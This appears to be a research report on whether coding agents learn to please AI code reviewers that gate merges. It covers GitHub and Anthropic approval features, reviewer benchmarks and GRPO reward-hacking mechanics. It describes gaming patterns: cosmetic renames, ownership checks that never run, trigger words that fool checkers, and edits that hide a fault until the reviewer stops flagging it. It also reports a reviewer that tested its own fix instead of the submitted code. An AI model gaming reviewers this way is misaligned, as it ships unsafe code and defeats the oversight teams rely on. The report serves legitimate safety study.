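# Do coding agents learn to please the AI reviewers that approve their code?

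## How AI reviewers came to decide what gets merged

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and edits code over many steps, running tools such as compilers and tests. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed code change, comments on it and may approve or block it. During 2025 and 2026, many software teams began using both, so AI now writes their code and also does the checking that colleagues used to do for each other. This arrangement could teach agents to win approval instead of writing safe code.

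Suppose a company asks a coding agent to add a page where customers can download their invoices. The AI reviewer blocks the agent's first version, commenting that the page never checks whether an invoice belongs to the customer who requests it. The agent edits the code and resubmits it, the reviewer approves, and the page goes live. The agent may have added a proper ownership check. It may have added one that protects the web page but leaves the same invoices open through the mobile app, in a file the reviewer never opened. Or it may only have moved the code around until the gap was harder to notice. In all three cases the record contains the same comment, edit and approval, so someone would have to test the running program or read the code carefully to know whether the second version is safer than the first.

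No published experiment appears to have trained a coding agent against a reviewer that controls real merges and then measured the safety of the agent's code. Any answer therefore has to draw on related evidence. This section begins with how merge checks work and how much power AI reviewers have over them.

### From branch to merge

A team keeps its code in a repository, and the version that users receive comes from the main branch. To change it, a coding agent first creates a separate branch, a working copy that leaves the main branch untouched, and saves its edits there as commits. It then opens a pull request, which submits the proposed change for checks before it merges. This triggers continuous integration (CI), a set of automatic checks that typically build the program, run its tests and look for formatting and type errors. CI catches changes that break existing tests but misses security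 holes that no test covers.

The AI reviewer looks for problems that CI misses. It reads the change, often with the surrounding code, and comments on particular lines. The agent reads the comments, edits the change and resubmits it, and the reviewer may then review it again. This cycle, called the revision loop, can repeat several times before the change is merged into the main branch or abandoned.

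A merge gate is a rule that stops a change from merging until named checks or approvals are in place. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, describes its rules in *About protected branches*. An administrator can require a fixed number of approving reviews and name CI checks that must pass (a skipped check counts as passing). Another setting cancels an approval when new commits alter the change, so that nobody can get one version approved and merge another. The administrator can also let pull requests merge automatically once they meet every requirement.

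*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a gate of this kind at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the change without seeing the history of the session that produced it. Once the pull request is open, CI runs, several agents search for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. A separate pass looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from the bug search or the security pass blocks the merge. A classifier sorts the change by risk and sets whether zero, one or two people must approve it, though some parts of the code always need a person's approval. A merge queue then reruns the checks against the latest main branch, and Anthropic's employees use the new code before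 it is released to the public.

Wang reports that between June and September 2026, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. This suggests that a smaller share of changes broke something, but it is weaker evidence about safety. A team reverts a change when somebody notices a problem, so the revert rate excludes undiscovered security holes and may exclude faults that the team fixed with a later change. The team also used several layers of checking at once, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much the AI reviewer contributed.

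### Advice and approval

Most AI reviewers were advisory at first, so a developer could disagree with a review and merge anyway. According to GitHub's 2025 documentation, its AI coding assistant, Copilot, always left a "Comment" review, which neither counted towards required approvals nor blocked a merge. Anthropic described its Code Review product in the same way during its research preview, when findings appeared as comments and the existing approval process stayed in place.

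An AI reviewer that can only comment can still hold up a merge. GitHub has a setting that blocks a pull request from merging until someone has resolved every comment on it, including Copilot's. Someone can resolve a comment without changing the code, but GitHub warns that Copilot may repeat a dismissed comment when it reviews the pull request again. The surest way to get rid of the comment is then to change the code until Copilot stops making it, which may not fix the fault.

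On 1 September 2026 GitHub introduced a way for Copilot to approve pull requests. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment alone doesn't affect merging, but if an administrator switches on approvals, Copilot's approval counts towards the number that the repository requires, just as a teammate's would. The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, and the author has to request another review.

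That last rule is a sensible precaution, and it also means that the same reviewer judges the change again after each edit. Copilot can also make the edits. A developer can click "Fix with Copilot" to send a review comment to Copilot's coding agent, which can add its fix to the same pull request. With approvals switched on, the same product can write, review and revise a change, then give the approval required to merge it.

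Anthropic went further in November with Claude Ship, a set of three agents that take a pull request through review, repair and approval (*Introducing Claude Ship*, 2026). Code Review finds problems. PR Steward works on failing checks, merge conflicts and review comments, but is designed not to approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals applies a policy file that the team keeps in its repository, and can approve routine changes by itself where the policy allows. Anthropic's stated reason is speed. It says that requiring a person to approve every change is easy to keep up with when people write every line, but many developers now build with agents.

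Individual developers can run much of this loop with a single command, `/ship`. According to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), the command commits the developer's pending work, opens a pull request and reviews it unless Code Review already has. It then fixes the findings it judges valid, and for up to seven days it watches the pull request and works on whatever comes back. Because the agent can reject findings, it can avoid pointless edits to satisfy mistaken ones, but it may also reject correct ones, so the loop depends on the agent's judgement as well as the reviewer's.

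Both companies keep people in control of the settings, but those settings can allow a change to merge when nobody but its author has looked at it. *Claude Approvals*, Anthropic's documentation for that agent, lists several ways this can happen. Claude's approval can satisfy a GitHub rule that requires one approval. If the policy doesn't require any people to approve, a pull request written by a bot can merge without any person having seen it. A rule that lets Claude approve also doesn't start a Code Review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed unless the team makes a review a condition of approval. Anthropic provides an observe mode, which shows what the policy would decide without enforcing it, so a team can look for such gaps first.

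The companies also differ on who controls the reviewer's instructions. Claude Approvals reads its policy from the default branch, which a pull request cannot change until it merges, and `/ship` will not commit changes to the files that set rules for Claude. Copilot reads a repository's custom review instructions from the branch under review. GitHub presents this as a convenience because teams can test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets a pull request change the guidance for its own review.

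Other organisations have made similar moves. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, now lets an AI reviewer approve its maintainers' pull requests, using a system modelled on one at Meta.

### What approval stands in for

The company in the invoice example wants safe code, but safety can't be measured directly at the moment of merging. The gate therefore relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as passing tests or a reviewer's approval. Human review is a proxy too, and Wang calls whether a person read the code "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong with it. Software teams have always worked with proxies, and a proxy can be useful for years as long as nothing heavily exploits its weaknesses.

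The more harmful mistake a reviewer can make is a false approval, where it approves a change that is unsafe or wrong. An invented example shows how revision can affect the number of false approvals. Of 100 changes, 10 are unsafe, and the reviewer blocks 8 of those and none of the safe ones. If the team discards the blocked changes, it merges 92, of which 2 are unsafe. If the agent revises the 8 instead, it might repair 6 and alter the other 2 so that the fault remains but the reviewer no longer detects it. The reviewer then approves all 8, and the team merges 100 changes, 4 of them unsafe. That is far fewer than the 10 it would have merged with no reviewer, but twice as many as the reviewer approved the first time. The approval rate has risen to 100%, which doesn't reflect the 4 unsafe changes.

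Training can produce the same drift on a larger scale. Developers train a model partly by giving its outputs a score, called the reward, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. When the reward is based on an AI reviewer's approval, reward hacking amounts to gaming the reviewer. This need not be deliberate. A training process that reinforces whatever gets approved will also reinforce some bad habits that the reviewer fails to catch, whether or not the model represents the reviewer internally.

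Revision within a single pull request, by contrast, does not retrain the model. The agent tries edits until one passes, and it starts the next pull request much as it started this one, unless it keeps notes or the developer later trains on the results. So if an agent sometimes games a merge gate during revision, that alone does not show that it has learned to do so.

### How common the arrangement is

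The best public count of agent-written pull requests reviewed by AI comes from Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*. They searched records of public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for traces of AI products, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author or an account name that only the vendor controls. They identified 2,830,284 pull requests written by agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) received at least one AI review. The product that wrote the change also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 pull requests that received both kinds of review.

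Nearly all of this is recent. In the first quarter of 2025 the researchers found 40 same-product reviews and 57 by another product. By the third quarter the counts were 57,080 and 25,492. The pattern also varies a great deal from one agent to the next:

| Agent that wrote the change | Pull requests reviewed by the same product | Pull requests reviewed by another product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 166,442 | 7,515 |
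| OpenAI Codex | 37,247 | 31,601 |
| Devin | 3,811 | 1,171 |
| Cursor | 0 | 2,309 |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2,042 |

Copilot's reviews of code written by Copilot make up four fifths of the cases in which one product both wrote and reviewed the code, so the total reflects the design of one popular product more than a general habit among developers. The near-zero figure for Claude Code predates Claude Ship, which packages Anthropic's coding agent and reviewer together, so a newer count could be quite different.

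The counts are lower bounds because some agents never sign their work and some merges remove the signature. They also exclude 1,733,535 candidate pull requests, almost all because the only evidence of an agent was the branch name, which any user can choose. Private repositories, which hold most commercial software, are missing too. The 8.8% share could be too high or too low, because AI may have reviewed the missing agent-written pull requests more or less often than the counted ones.

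The figures also don't show how often an AI reviewer decided a merge. The researchers collected only AI reviews, and people may have reviewed the same pull requests. Copilot reviewed about three quarters of the 248,641 pull requests, and the data end more than four months before GitHub allowed Copilot's approval to count, so for most of the sample the AI reviewer could only advise. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb establish that AI review of AI-written code was already widespread when GitHub introduced that option, but nothing yet shows at the same scale how many teams have turned it on.

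A shared product name also doesn't reliably indicate a shared model, because one product can run several models and two rival products can run the same one. Public records rarely show which model was used. To judge how independent a reviewer is, one needs to know whether its model belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the code, since two members of a family may overlook the same faults. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share training data, methods or weights (the numerical values set during training). Of the four products that both wrote and reviewed code in quantity, three left more comments on average on their own pull requests than on others', so products may not be more lenient with their own code.

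Surveys can cover work inside private companies, but they rely on what people report. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey and benefits if the subject looks urgent. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. Both can be true if an AI reviews the code first and a person reviews it afterwards, but these figures don't measure how closely the person reads it. When asked how well they understand AI-generated code, 58% said they grasp the intent but not every detail.

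Survey respondents were also asked who is accountable for how a change behaves in production when one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. Only 22% said their organisations track the defects that escape review and reach users. The accountable person would need that count, because without it a team cannot tell how many of its approvals were mistaken.

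## What AI reviewers catch and what they let through

Counting the defects that escape review takes months, because many surface long after the merge. Researchers can measure a reviewer's mistakes sooner by giving it changes with known faults. In these tests, some reviewers miss about 1% of faulty programs, while others miss more than 90% of the known defects in real pull requests. Interpreting these figures requires knowing what each reviewer could see and which faults the test contained.

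### What a reviewer reads and writes

The simplest reviewer reads only the diff, the lines that a pull request adds and removes. This is fast and cheap, but many faults lie in how the new lines interact with code outside the diff. In the invoice example, the reviewer never opened the file that contained the mobile app's code. Other reviewers can search the whole repository, and some can run commands to execute the program or write their own tests. Wang and Smith explain in *The Verification Stack* that OpenHands, a company that makes coding agents, uses both approaches. One agent reviews the diff, and another starts the software and tries out the changed feature as a user would.

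A reviewer usually produces a list of findings. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) sets out a format in which each finding includes a file, a range of lines, a type of problem, a severity, a description and sometimes a suggested fix. At a merge gate, the reviewer also gives a verdict.

An AI reviewer that only reads a patch can miss a fault in it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, gave a small language model a faulty patch to Django, a Python framework for building websites. The patch checks whether a value is True or False, but the number 1 also passes because Python treats it as equal to True. The model voted to accept the patch five times out of five. When the researchers added a packet of automatic warnings, including one about the odd comparison, it voted to reject five times out of five. But with packets like this, it also rejected 75.5% of the acceptable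 patches in the study's core set, so its correct answer on the Django patch may owe more to a general tendency to reject than to understanding the fault.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that are real problems, and recall is the share of the real problems that it finds. If a change contains four faults and the reviewer posts five comments, three of which each describe a different fault, its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. For verdicts, recall is the share of unsafe changes that the reviewer blocks, and precision is the share of its blocks that fall on unsafe changes. Low recall leads to false approvals, and low precision wastes the time of whoever handles the blocks.

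Companies often report how many comments led to a code change, because this is much easier to count. Wang and Smith define precision as the share of the reviewer's suggestions that end up in the merged code, and give a pull request with no suggestions a perfect score. This share is a reasonable rough measure when a knowledgeable author decides which suggestions to follow. But if a coding agent does whatever the reviewer asks, nearly every suggestion will end up in the code, including the bad ones.

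### How OpenAI weighed the two

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained for Codex, its coding agent. They wanted it to post a comment only when the expected benefit outweighs the expected cost, so they aimed for findings that maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

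Suppose a real fault would take an hour to deal with later, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. Posting a comment with a 70% chance of being correct saves 42 − 10 − 6 = 26 minutes on average, so the reviewer should post it. At 20%, the result is 12 − 10 − 16 = −14 minutes, so it should not. The break-even point is 37.5%. If the fault would take ten hours instead, the break-even point drops to about 5%, so under this rule the reviewer should mention even a doubtful security hole, provided it recognises how serious the hole would be.

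OpenAI gave up some recall for higher precision, reasoning that developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. Users can adjust this balance by instructing the reviewer to report only the most certain and critical faults, or as much as possible. The default suits a tool that advises people who still make the final decision. If a merge gate instead approves code whenever the reviewer posts nothing, it will also approve code with possible faults that the reviewer was too unsure to report. A team using the rule this way would have to include the full damage from an unsafe merge in the "cost saved".

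When reviewing code, OpenAI's GPT-5 model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the repository and run code than when it saw only the diff. Further training on code review improved it again. OpenAI keeps this reviewer separate from the checks it uses to train models to write code. Those checks can be oversensitive, because a false alarm during training doesn't interrupt anyone, and they can use extra information about the task that a reviewer of real pull requests lacks.

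In October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. That response rate is decent evidence that the comments are useful, but it doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues measured recall and found that the reviewer caught a large share of known serious faults even with little compute. However, an earlier AI reviewer had found those faults and people had confirmed them, so the test can't detect kinds of fault that both reviewers overlook.

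### One pass through a merge gate

Suppose a team's agents submit 1,000 changes, of which 50 are unsafe, and the reviewer judges each change once. The team can choose between a strict setting and a quieter one:

| | Strict setting | Quieter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe changes blocked | 40 of 50 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Safe changes blocked | 95 of 950 (10%) | 19 of 950 (2%) |
| False alarms among all blocks | 95 of 135 (70%) | 19 of 49 (39%) |
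| Unsafe changes among all approvals | 10 of 865 (1.2%) | 20 of 951 (2.1%) |

Developers would probably prefer the quieter setting because they would have 49 blocks to look into instead of 135, and most of those 49 would be justified. But it lets through twice as many unsafe changes as the strict setting. Going back to the strict setting would stop 10 more unsafe changes but raise 76 more false alarms, or about eight for each unsafe change stopped. That might be worthwhile for payment software but a waste of time for an internal dashboard.

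Precision also depends on the code coming in. If 200 of the 1,000 changes were unsafe, the strict setting would block 160 of them along with 80 safe ones. False alarms would fall from 70% of blocks to 33%, while the number of unsafe changes approved would rise from 10 to 40. A team that watched only precision would think its reviewer had improved, when in fact its agents had started writing worse code. (All of this assumes that the team discards blocked changes.)

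### Short programs with known answers

Jin and Chen reported in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026) that models often reject correct code. They gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one to judge. The models could read the code but not run it. When the researchers asked only for a verdict, OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions on one set of tasks and accepted 2.4% of the faulty ones. When they also asked it to explain any rejection and fix the code, it rejected 73.2% of the correct solutions and accepted none of the faulty ones. So changing the prompt can make the same model a much stricter reviewer.

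The problem now looks much smaller. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models and checked the answer key. The released tests for the largest set of tasks never ran, so every program that loaded had passed. An audit against stronger tests still accepted 79 programs that turned out to have real defects, and some of the supposed false alarms were correct reports of these defects. With the corrected answers, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when giving only a verdict and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. They accepted about 1% of the faulty programs either way. The search for hidden defects concentrated on programs that the models had rejected, so the corrected rates may be slightly too low.

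The remaining false alarms can do damage if an agent acts on them. When the models rejected programs that still seemed correct after all the checks, 35 of their 121 proposed fixes broke the program or failed to run. *CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to verify an AI reviewer's findings before passing them to a coding agent.

Farrag also tested Codex as a reviewer, with permission to run code. It accepted none of 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones, a higher rate than the average of the six models without tools. This may be partly because of how Codex ran its tests. According to the logs, in 168 of the 171 reviews where it used commands, it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so it never tested whether the fault it had reported was real.

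### Real pull requests

A 1% miss rate on short functions does not carry over to real software, where a fault may depend on several files and nobody has written down exactly what the code should do. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) started from bugs that users had reported in open-source Python projects and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, which gave 174 pull requests with one known defect each. The best systems found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found only 8.1%, but LLM judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful, so a developer reading them would have had little reason to suspect how much it was missing.

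These are hard cases because every defect had already got through whatever review the project gave it. The other eight systems in the comparison couldn't run code and used models weaker than the best available in late 2026. Still, the authors conclude that AI reviewers should assist people rather than decide whether code gets merged.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on problems that human reviewers had caught. It turned 234 human comments on 184 pull requests into automatic tests. An AI reviewer commented on the original code, a coding agent revised the code in response, and the tests checked whether the revision addressed the human's concern. Revisions based on Claude Code's reviews passed 32.1% of the tests, and those based on Codex's passed 20.1%. Four reviewers together reached 41.5%.

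Most of the tests only inspect the text of the code, and can fail a revision that solves the problem in a different way from the human's. On the 42 tests that run the code, Codex and Claude Code both scored 38.1%, even though Codex posted 1.8 comments per pull request and Claude Code posted 7.3. Claude Code's extra comments gave it no advantage on faults that change what a program does, though 42 tests is a small sample.

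Every pull request in both benchmarks contains a known problem, so neither benchmark can measure how often a reviewer would block a clean change. *Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes 250 clean changes among 2,500, for which the right response is "No comment", but it combines both kinds of case into one score.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) is the closest test of a merge gate. Two of its authors work at Trust My Bot, whose software uses an AI reviewer as a gate. They took 90 Django patches written by coding agents, all of which passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. Stronger tests and a later check of the labels marked 55 as wrong. Three Anthropic models reviewed every patch at three effort levels, which control how much work a model does before answering. The models had the full repository and could write and run their own tests.

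| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected (low / medium / high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% |

At high effort, Opus 5.5 caught 55% of the wrong patches and blocked 6% of the correct ones, slightly worse on both counts than the quieter setting in the example above. Its reviews would still help if one patch in six were wrong, as in the public data on Django patches. Without a reviewer, 83.3% of patches would be correct, compared with 91.2% of those Opus approved.

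These rates are much worse than Farrag's partly because the patches had already passed the ordinary tests, so any remaining faults were ones those tests couldn't catch. An AI reviewer that runs after CI is in the same position. But the label "wrong" is unreliable here. A model reviewed the 55 wrong patches and judged that, for 32 of them, the original bug report didn't require the behaviour that the stronger test checks. It judged that the report clearly required it for only 6, and Opus accepted just one of those at medium or high effort. I think the acceptance rates are an upper estimate of how often these models approve code that a user would call broken.

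In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer's comments described the defect that made it wrong. A better search for defects would not have changed those verdicts, because the reviewer had already decided that the defect didn't matter enough to block the patch.

### Which misses an agent could learn

A reviewer that misses 20% of faults might miss them at random, so the same change could get a different verdict if reviewed again. Or it might always miss one kind of fault, such as a missing ownership check in a file outside the diff, and catch everything else.

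Suppose an AI reviewer approves 20% of a coding agent's unsafe changes. If these misses are random, every unsafe change has the same chance of approval, so the agent can't reliably learn which faults will pass. If the reviewer instead always misses one kind of fault and catches the rest, training that favours approved code will come to favour that kind. When its share of the agent's faults grows from a fifth to half, the reviewer's miss rate rises from 20% to 50%, even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

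The available evidence suggests that many misses are systematic. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews at high effort and got the same verdict every time, although with so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%. The patch under review explained about 56% of the variation in what the reviewers caught, while the choice of model and effort explained only 5%. In a follow-up, all three models accepted the same two wrong patches at every level of effort. The models belong to one family, so a different company's model might have caught them.

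False alarms seem less likely than correct findings to recur when a model reviews the same code again. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from the security company Snyk, had models scan the same code five times. Of the 158 distinct findings that matched a known vulnerability, 134 (84.8%) appeared in all five runs, compared with only 22 of the 161 other findings (13.7%). Some of those 161 may be real vulnerabilities, since the list of known vulnerabilities came from Snyk's own scanner. Farrag saw a similar difference. Only 2.6% of all repeated verdicts changed, but 28 of 167 rejections of programs labelled correct (16.8%) became acceptances the second time.

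AI reviewers can wrongly reject code for recurring reasons even when their individual verdicts vary. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting code labeled correct, and four complaints made up 87.2% of them: faulty logic, a requirement the task never stated, a mistake at a boundary value, and a misreading of the task. Some of these complaints were probably justified, since the answer key contained errors. If a reviewer keeps inventing the same requirement, an agent could learn to satisfy it with needless code. This is wasteful but usually less dangerous than learning what the reviewer overlooks.

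An agent can learn to exploit a reviewer's misses only if the reviewer repeats them on the same patch and the missed faults share a feature that the agent can reproduce in new code. One candidate is resemblance to a fix the reviewer remembers. Shen and colleagues found that Opus, at high effort, accepted 57% of wrong patches when it could reproduce the project's official fix from memory, and 31% when it could reproduce only part of it. Those bugs may simply be harder to review, but if resemblance is the cause, an agent could win approval by making its patch look like a familiar solution. None of these studies tested whether a coding agent would learn to do this, since the code was already written when the reviewer saw it.

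## How training on a reviewer's verdict rewards its mistakes

Reinforcement learning is the most direct way for a coding agent to learn what a reviewer overlooks. The model being trained, called the policy, produces several answers to each task, and training favours the ones that score best. Another language model that scores the answers is called an LLM judge. An AI reviewer can be the judge, with approval counting as 1 and rejection as 0.

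### From verdict to update

One widely used training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each task, the policy produces a group of answers and the judge gives each answer a reward, r. GRPO then works out an advantage, A, for each answer i:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

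Suppose an agent writes eight patches for the missing ownership check in the invoice example, and the reviewer approves two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each approved patch gets an advantage of 1.62 and each rejected patch gets −0.54. The update makes the approved patches more likely and the rejected ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If the reviewer approves all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

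GRPO keeps the policy from changing too fast in two ways. It limits how much changing the probability of any token (a word or piece of a word) can improve the training objective in a single update. It also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, though some developers omit this penalty.

In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If an approved patch protects the web page but not the mobile app, the update reinforces the whole patch, including the gap. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of training with imperfect checkers, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

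### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is what the judge adds to or subtracts from the score for features that don't make the answer better, such as a confident tone. Noise is random variation in the score. Reward hacking, in these terms, means that the average bias in the scores for the policy's answers rises during training while the answers' average quality stays level or falls.

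The advantage depends only on the reviewer's total score, so a point gained through bias counts as much as a point gained through quality. The policy can't raise the noise, because noise doesn't depend on what the answer contains. Training therefore raises both quality and bias, and the one that is easier to raise increases faster.

Training can spread a common habit faster than a rare one that earns more points. Roughly, a habit that appears in a share p of the answers and adds d points to the score spreads at a rate of about p(1 − p)d. Suppose 1% of the agent's patches also add the ownership check to the mobile app's code, which earns 3 extra points. Another 20% include a comment stating that the code verifies ownership, which earns half a point whether or not it is true. The real fix spreads at 0.01 × 0.99 × 3 = 0.03 and the comment at 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. The comment spreads more than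 twice as fast, although the fix earns six times as many points.

This early lead may not last. Once nearly every patch has the comment, the remaining differences in score come from quality. But if the reviewer only approves or rejects, and the comment is enough to win approval, every patch passes. Every advantage is then zero, and the agent stops improving.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of stall on purpose. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using an exact checker to which they had added particular mistakes. In one version, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word, and its progress stalled. In another version the word was "python", and the model learned to write what looked like Python code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi give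 the final accuracies as 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" mistake and 0.6% with the "python" mistake. "Certainly" was usually followed by sound arithmetic, whereas "python" came with a bad way of doing sums.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much its mistakes would harm the trained model. In one test, the checker accepted near misses on either side of the right answer, and the model's accuracy levelled off. When Egashira and colleagues then had it accept near misses on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained model did worse, probably because those mistakes pushed the model's answers in one direction.

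Random mistakes do much less harm. When Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors to the rewards of a model learning to write short programs, error rates of up to 20% left its average score within about one percentage point of training without errors. (Their confidence intervals allow for larger losses.) In theory, random errors weaken the learning signal by a factor of

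1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

At Claude Opus 5.5's high-effort error rates in the Django test, the factor is 1 − 0.45 − 0.06 = 0.49. If these mistakes were random, an agent trained on Opus's verdicts would still learn to write correct patches, but from about half the signal. This is the optimistic case, because many of Opus's misses seem systematic.

None of this requires intent to deceive, and a habit can start out useful. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, policies picked up a bias sooner when the answers that showed it tended to be good anyway. An agent might likewise start adding tests because patches with tests are usually better, then keep adding them even when the new ones no longer check anything.

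### Which mistake comes first

A reviewer may have dozens of blind spots, and an agent in training won't learn them all at once. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple rule for predicting which one it will exploit first. The policy has to produce a pattern before the judge can reward it, so what matters is the number of wrongly rewarded examples in each training step. They call this number the pattern's exposure:

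exposure = N × (how often the policy produces the pattern) × (how often the judge wrongly accepts it)

Suppose an agent writes 256 patches per step (N = 256), on tasks where the reviewer approves few of them. In 4% of the patches, the agent makes a cosmetic fix, such as renaming a function so that it sounds as if it checks ownership, and the reviewer accepts 30% of these. In another 0.5%, it writes a proper check but never calls it, and the reviewer accepts 90% of these.

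| | Cosmetic fix | Check that never runs |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent produces it | 4% | 0.5% |
| How often the reviewer accepts it | 30% | 90% |
| Wrongly rewarded patches per step | 3.1 | 1.2 |

The agent will probably learn the cosmetic fix first, even though the reviewer catches it 70% of the time. A team that tested only the reviewer would have considered the check that never runs more dangerous.

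The rule leaves out how often the reviewer approves everything else. A pattern becomes more common only if its approval rate is above the average for its group, because otherwise its average advantage isn't positive. Lyu and colleagues therefore also tried a refined score, which multiplies the pattern's frequency by the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate, measured in standard deviations. The cosmetic fix scores highest as long as the reviewer approves less than about 21% of all patches on these tasks. Above that level, the check that never runs scores highest, and above 30%, the training makes the cosmetic fix rarer.

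The agent may also learn to exploit a lesser blind spot first and the reviewer's worst one later in training. Once most patches are cosmetic fixes, the average approval rate moves towards 30%. The reviewer still approves 90% of patches that add a check that never runs, so if the agent keeps producing a few of these, their large advantage over the average can make them the most common kind.

### Hard tasks

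On a hard task, a false approval also moves the policy further. With eight answers in a group and a share q of them approved, GRPO gives each approved answer an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

| Patches approved out of 8 | Advantage of each approved patch | Advantage of each rejected patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |

If seven of the agent's eight attempts are honest failures and the eighth is a bad patch that the reviewer approves, that patch gets an advantage of 2.47. On a task where the reviewer approves six of the eight patches, a bad patch among those six gets only 0.54.

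When most patches are correct, the average approval rate is high, and training makes a kind of wrong patch more common only if the reviewer approves it more often than that average. If one Django patch in six is wrong and Opus 5.5 reviews them as it did in the test, it approves about 86% of all patches but only 45% of the wrong ones, so training on its verdicts would make wrong patches rarer overall. Any particular kind of wrong patch that Opus approves nearly every time would still become slightly more common.

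### Testing the rule

Lyu and colleagues tested exposure by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The reward came only from an LLM judge that compared each answer with the correct one. They also ran a gold check, a more trustworthy measure that didn't affect the reward, to see which answers were actually right.

The researchers looked for 14 kinds of empty answer known to fool judges, such as a lone punctuation mark or a bare claim that the answer is correct. On its own, the model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. To get it to exploit the judge at all, they first took 2,000 of its own correct answers, replaced some with empty ones, and fine-tuned the model on the result. Each kind of empty answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the model so that each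 kind was rare in one version and common in another.

Before training with GRPO, the researchers measured how often each judge accepted each kind of empty answer and how often each version of the model produced it. They then ran the training 36 times with seven judges, using easy problems in 12 runs, hard ones in 21, and hard ones without any planted patterns in 3. The original model had solved the easy problems in five to seven of eight attempts and the hard ones in one or two. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of all answers that were wrong, fit the pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

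In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6 of these runs, and the pattern that the model produced most often in only 2. Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin, and doubling it roughly halved the number of steps beforehand.

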